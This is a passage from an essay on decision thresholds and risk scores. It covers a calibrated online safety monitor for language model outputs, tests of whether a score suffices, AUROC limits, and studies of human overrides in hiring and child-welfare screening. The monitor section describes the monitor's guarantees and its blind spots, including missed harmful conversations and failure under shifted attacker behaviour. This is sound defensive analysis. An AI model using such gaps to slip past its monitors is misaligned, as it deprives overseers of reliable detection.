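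These estimates are uncertain, and the improvement for GPT-5-chat could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 50 percentage points. The study switched all three steps on or off together, so it doesn't separate the benefit of detecting risks from the benefit of better instructions. A language model played the patients, using profiles based on real accounts. The study measured psychologists' opinions of the responses, which may differ from how the responses affect people in distress. Most of the researchers work for Sword Health, a health company.

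The psychologists mostly agreed on whether a conversation contained a risk, but they agreed less often on which message first showed it. When they disagreed, their choices were about two messages apart on average. The timing matters because a system that responds only once the risk is clear may be too late, but responding at the first hint may drive away someone who only wanted to talk.

### One threshold with a guaranteed error rate

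Despite these difficulties, a single cutoff may be enough for the narrower task of raising an alarm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor of this kind. As a language model writes, a second model, the verifier, repeatedly estimates the probability that the output is safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below a threshold λ.

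To choose λ, they use examples that people or another model have already labelled as safe or unsafe. Let n be the number of safe examples, R(λ) the share of them that would cause a false alarm, and ε the highest acceptable rate of false alarms. They choose the highest threshold for which

n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

With 99 safe examples and a limit of 10%, the threshold may cause at most nine false alarms, because (9 + 1)/100 is 10%. The average rate of false alarms on new safe outputs will then be at most 10%. A stricter version of the method keeps the rate below the limit with a chosen probability, such as 95%, but usually needs more examples and catches fewer unsafe outputs.

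In tests on mathematical reasoning and harmful conversations, both versions met their guarantees. They were competitive with a more complex method that estimates a separate distribution for each step, and raised alarms earlier. On the mathematics problems, they typically flagged a wrong solution about halfway through.

The guarantee covers only one kind of error at a time. A limit on false alarms doesn't ensure that the monitor catches anything, since a monitor that never raised an alarm would meet it. A company can use the same approach to limit missed detections instead. How much the monitor catches depends on the verifier. With a verifier trained for the task, the monitor caught nearly all the harmful answers in one dataset, but it caught fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations in another dataset when the verifier was a general-purpose one.

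This guarantee, like the one for cascades in *LEC*, holds only on average and assumes that new outputs resemble the labelled examples, which they may not if attackers change their behaviour.

Most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if it rarely flags harmless conversations. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and the monitor catches 80% of harmful conversations but also flags 5% of harmless ones. It would raise about 62 false alarms for each correct one. Ending the conversation after every alarm would be hard to justify unless the harm were very serious, but a quick second check might well be worthwhile at the same threshold.

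## Testing a score and deciding when to keep a threshold

An organisation that already uses a score can test whether the score is enough to choose the right action by comparing the results of different actions in cases with the same score.

### Comparing actions at the same score

To test a score, an organisation first collects cases with nearly equal scores, say between 0.29 and 0.31, so that the score explains little of the difference between them. It then assigns the available actions at random, or tries each action on the same case if it can replay the case, as developers do with AI agents. If a fact that staff knew before the decision predicts which action does better in these cases, the score alone is not enough to choose the action.

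Suppose a hospital does this with 800 patients who all have a 30% risk of a serious complication. It gives a drug to a random half of them:

| Patients | Number | Complications without the drug | Complications with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy kidneys | 600 | 30% | 18% |
| Poor kidney function | 200 | 30% | 42% |
| All | 800 | 30% | 24% |

The drug helps on average, so a hospital that had only the score would give it to everyone. Withholding it from patients with poor kidney function would lower the overall complication rate from 24% to 21%.

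The score fails the test because the best action differs between the two groups. A difference in the drug's effects would not be enough on its own, and this affects how much data the hospital needs. In the table, the two effects differ by 24 percentage points with a standard error of about 8, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that the drug harms the second group is weaker, because the estimated harm is 12 points with a standard error of about 7. If the hospital tried dozens of facts before it found this one, it should check the result on new patients.

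Luck can make a score look worse than it is. Suppose two actions each succeed half the time in every case, independently of each other. Only the first will succeed in a quarter of the cases, and only the second in another quarter, so the best action will seem to vary even though nothing could have predicted which one would succeed. Testing the score therefore requires checking whether a known fact predicts the better action, not just whether the better action varies.

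Zhang and colleagues measure whether a score is enough to choose the best action. They train one model to predict the best action from the score alone and another to predict it from the score and other known facts, then compare the two on new cases. Across 84 sets of runs, the second model's advantage correlated at 0.72 with how much a controller gained by using the extra facts. Part of this correlation is automatic, because both calculations use the same facts. But the advantage measured with one AI agent also predicted the gain with another, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.56 in the two directions. The agents did similar tasks, so it is unclear how well the measure would work on different ones.

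A negative result is harder to interpret. It may mean that the score is enough, that the decisive fact was not among those tested, or that there were too few cases.

### Why AUROC and calibration cannot answer the question

In the table, the score is perfectly calibrated for outcomes without the drug in both groups of patients. A second hospital could have the same scores and the same complications among untreated patients, but with a drug that helps everyone equally. The score alone is enough to decide who should get the drug only in the second hospital, but its AUROC and calibration are the same in both because these measures depend only on the scores and the untreated outcomes.

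Researchers still mostly use measures of this kind. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of the conferences, where more than half of the papers used it. AUROC was the most common at the third, a health conference.

Flores and colleagues recommend measures based on regret. They point out that for a calibrated score, AUROC amounts to an average of regret over many cutoffs, but the model's own scores determine how much each cutoff counts and so, in effect, how bad a missed cancer is assumed to be compared with a false alarm. The Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the probabilities, counts every cutoff from 0 to 1 equally. Flores and colleagues propose a version that counts only plausible cutoffs, such as those between 5% and 20%.

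This is a better way to choose between two risk scores, but it assumes that each kind of error does the same harm in every case. It therefore can't distinguish the two hospitals either, because doing so requires data on the drug's effects.

### Why ordinary records mislead

A hospital's past records don't provide such data if the hospital always gave the drug above a cutoff and never below it, because no two patients with the same score were treated differently. Liu and colleagues state that, in general, estimating the effect of an action requires each kind of case to have had some chance of getting it and some chance of not getting it. Comparing patients just above the cutoff with those just below it can help estimate the drug's effect, but only for patients near the cutoff.

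If doctors sometimes departed from the cutoff, the records include both treated and untreated patients with the same score. But the doctors had reasons for their choices, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

Past decisions can also hide outcomes. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, and a bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan. Liu and colleagues explain that testing a score only on cases with known outcomes may be a poor guide to how it performs in the whole population. For example, a credit score can look more accurate or fairer among approved applicants than it is among all applicants.

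Some random assignment is therefore hard to avoid. It is easiest to justify where staff disagree about the right action, often near the cutoff. But the conflicting cases may be elsewhere, as with the AI agents whose failure scores were above 0.7. If none of the actions is dangerous, an organisation can randomise a small share of cases at every score.

The organisation also has to repeat the test when conditions change. *HalluPrism* (2026), a study of when multimodal AI models should decline to answer, shows that if the relation between score and risk changes after deployment, a tested cutoff can let through a far higher share of bad answers than it did in the test.

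### When a richer summary does more harm than good

Even if the test shows that a score is not enough, replacing it with a richer summary may make decisions worse. The richer summary reduces the abstraction loss, but it requires more estimates from the same data, and errors in those estimates lead to wrong choices.

Suppose the patients with a given score belong to ten groups of equal size. Treatment is worth 1.2 per patient in nine of the groups and −0.8 in the tenth, so it is worth 1 on average. Treating everyone loses 0.08 per patient compared with treating only the nine groups that benefit. The hospital doesn't know these values and has to estimate them from a trial. It can estimate one average for all the patients, or a separate value for each group, and then treat wherever the estimate is positive.

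In a small trial, the standard error of each group's estimate is 2. A trial four times as large halves it, and one 16 times as large halves it again. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, these are the expected losses per patient, including the 0.08:

| Size of the trial | One estimate for the score | Ten separate estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 4 times as large | 0.08 | 0.14 |
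| 16 times as large | 0.08 | 0.01 |

With the two smaller trials, the hospital does better using the score alone, even though the score is not enough for the decision. Separate estimates do harm mostly because they lead the hospital to withhold treatment from patients in the nine groups that benefit. With the largest trial, separate estimates are clearly better.

The hospital could also treat everyone with that score by default and make an exception only for a group with strong evidence of harm. This avoids most of the harm from noisy estimates, but it misses the tenth group until there is enough data.

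Zhang and colleagues found signs of estimation error in their experiments. On arithmetic problems, a combination of several scores had a regret of 0.476, slightly worse than the 0.469 for the failure score alone. On HotpotQA, the controller with all the facts had a regret of 0.442, compared with 0.434 for the failure score. Choosing among methods can also add error. In their main experiment, they picked one of four decision rules for each run by testing them on only 4 to 20 cases, and the average regret was 0.110, compared with 0.069 when they used the same facts and fixed the rule in advance.

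### The case for simple thresholds

In his classic paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that adding up a few sensible predictors with equal weights often predicts better than expert judgement, and can come close to a formula with weights fitted to the data. Fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample, which matters most when the sample is small. Equal weights avoid this problem because they are not estimated from the sample.

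Later results from social policy are similar. Liu and colleagues describe the Fragile Families Challenge, in which researchers used a large survey of children and their families to predict outcomes such as eviction and school grades. Machine learning did only about as well as simple models that used a few variables chosen by experts. In another study, information about schools and districts was as useful as individual risk scores for directing help to possible dropouts. Liu and colleagues also call a one-variable model of police misconduct competitive, although its recall (the share of bad cases it caught) was 25% to 30% lower than that of a modern method. That seems a large loss if the extra data cost little to collect.

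These results support simple scores, but not necessarily scores of baseline risk. A hospital could instead build a simple score by adding up a few signs that a patient would benefit from treatment.

Baseline risk is a good basis for a threshold when the action works for nearly everyone who needs it. An umbrella keeps people dry whenever it rains, so the chance of rain is enough to decide whether to take one. Liu and colleagues suggest that cash grants to people at risk of homelessness in Los Angeles may be similar. If a grant nearly always prevents homelessness, the county only needs to know who would otherwise lose their home.

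Thresholds also have advantages that a comparison of expected utilities leaves out. People with the same score get the same treatment, whoever is on duty, so an official has less room to favour a friend. An auditor can check thousands of past decisions by comparing the score, the cutoff and the action. The public can argue about a cutoff before anyone applies it. These are strong reasons to keep a threshold for decisions about benefits or bail, where people care about the procedure as well as the result. But a consistent rule also repeats the same mistake in every similar case.

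### Should people override scores?

Many organisations keep a simple threshold and let staff make exceptions. Two studies of this practice had opposite results.

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that recruit for a low-skilled service job similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated 48% of applicants green, 32% yellow and 20% red, and hiring managers could follow or ignore the rating. The study measured success mainly by how long new workers stayed, because every firm paid for training and half of the workers who had left did so within 99 days.

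The test was useful. Among workers who had left, those rated green stayed 12 days longer on average than those rated yellow, who stayed 18 days longer than those rated red. An earlier version of *Discretion in Hiring* estimates that introducing the test made workers stay about 15% longer.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception when, for example, a manager hired an applicant rated yellow while one rated green was not hired. Their data on hiring with the test cover 445 managers and about 91,000 hires. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even when their applicants had similar ratings. In the firms that recorded output per hour, they found no sign that these managers were choosing more productive workers instead.

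The study compares managers and did not randomise exceptions. The data also don't include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all took other jobs would seem to have overruled the test. Hoffman and colleagues tried to limit these problems with statistical controls, which can't remove them entirely.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies a child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, in the United States. Call workers decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses government records about the family to score each report from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is high enough, the tool marks the report for mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

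A software fault then caused the tool to display some wrong scores. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and analysed 11,802 reports. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with around 30% of the others. The investigations support these choices, because social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, and for 15% of the others.

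Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports marked as mandatory and 57% of those marked by mistake, compared with about 45% of all reports. Workers did pay attention to the tool. Among reports that deserved the mandatory mark, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards.

The two studies asked different questions, so their findings don't conflict. De-Arteaga and colleagues looked at whether people noticed scores that the software had miscalculated, while Hoffman and colleagues looked at whether people did better than a test that was working. Hiring managers might also have noticed a broken test, and call workers may have been wrong to overrule some correct scores.

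Differences in information probably explain much of the rest. The call workers heard the report and could look up the original records, which were right even when the tool's inputs were wrong. The managers had interviews and CVs, which may reveal little about how long someone will stay in a repetitive job. Motives may matter too. The managers rarely supervised the people they hired, so they could hire an applicant they liked without having to work with them later. The call workers needed approval to overrule the most serious warnings.

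De-Arteaga and colleagues also think it helped that the call workers had learned to make decisions before the tool existed. But managers at the firms had also hired people before the test, so this experience can't be enough on its own.

Someone who overrides a score claims to know something the score leaves out, and an organisation can test that claim by comparing different actions taken at the same score. It could ask staff to record a reason for each proposed override and then, if this is safe, carry out a random half of the overrides. If overrides made for a particular reason lead to better results than following the score, staff should keep making them, and the organisation may be able to turn the reason into a rule.

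### Choosing a remedy

An organisation should try better cutoffs first, because they take little effort to try. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, routing on the failure score had a regret of 0.506. The best cutoffs and order of actions, chosen with hindsight, would have reduced it to 0.275. This is a large improvement, but a single score trained on the results of intervening had a regret of 0.229 without hindsight.

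If new cutoffs aren't enough, the choice depends on what the score is missing:

| Remedy | What it restores | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Second cutoff with a middle zone | A chance to gather evidence on doubtful cases | Delay and staff time |
| Second score | One missing quantity, such as the chance that help will work | Data on that quantity and a more complex rule |
| Override rule | Known exceptions, or facts that only staff can see | Extra reviews, less consistency and more room for bias |
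| Decision tree | Several separate facts, in a form people can check | Time to collect the facts and test the branches |
| Score trained on the benefit of acting | The comparison between actions | Random assignment or replay, and retraining when the actions change |

A middle zone is useful if a further test can settle the doubtful cases. *Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for placing this zone, with the PSA blood test for prostate cancer as an example. Conditions other than cancer can raise PSA. The user chooses what share of cases to decide, say 90%, and the method finds the zone that leaves the fewest errors among the decided cases. Under the paper's assumptions, the best zone is centred on the score at which the risk is 50%.

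Centring the middle zone on 50% is right only if a missed cancer is as bad as a false alarm. If it is nine times as bad, the difficult decisions are around 10%, and the zone may miss them. Wei and colleagues avoid setting a penalty for leaving a case undecided because it is hard to determine, but someone who chooses to decide 90% of cases has implicitly set one. A middle zone also does not help with conflicting cases outside it, such as the agents with failure scores above 0.7.

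For those agents, a second score that estimates the value of a handoff would help, but two scores aren't always better than one well-chosen score. When Zhang and colleagues made the expert take a random step a quarter of the time, predicting only the value of the handoff gave a regret of 0.058, compared with 0.099 for predicting the value of both actions. They did only six runs, so the difference may be due to chance.

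An override rule suits a few recognisable exceptions, such as a single extreme vital sign in NEWS2. A decision tree such as SSVC is better when several facts matter and people need to see how each affected the result, though the tree is reliable only if good evidence supports its branches.

A score trained on the benefit of acting is the most direct remedy, but usually the hardest to build. Zhang and colleagues took about twice as long to record both continuing and intervening as to record continuing alone. In an experiment with four possible actions, they kept 92% of the improvement with a quarter of the extra runs, chosen where the model was least certain, and 76% with a tenth. A hospital would need a trial instead, perhaps a large one like the kindergarten trial in Sharma and Wilder's comparison.
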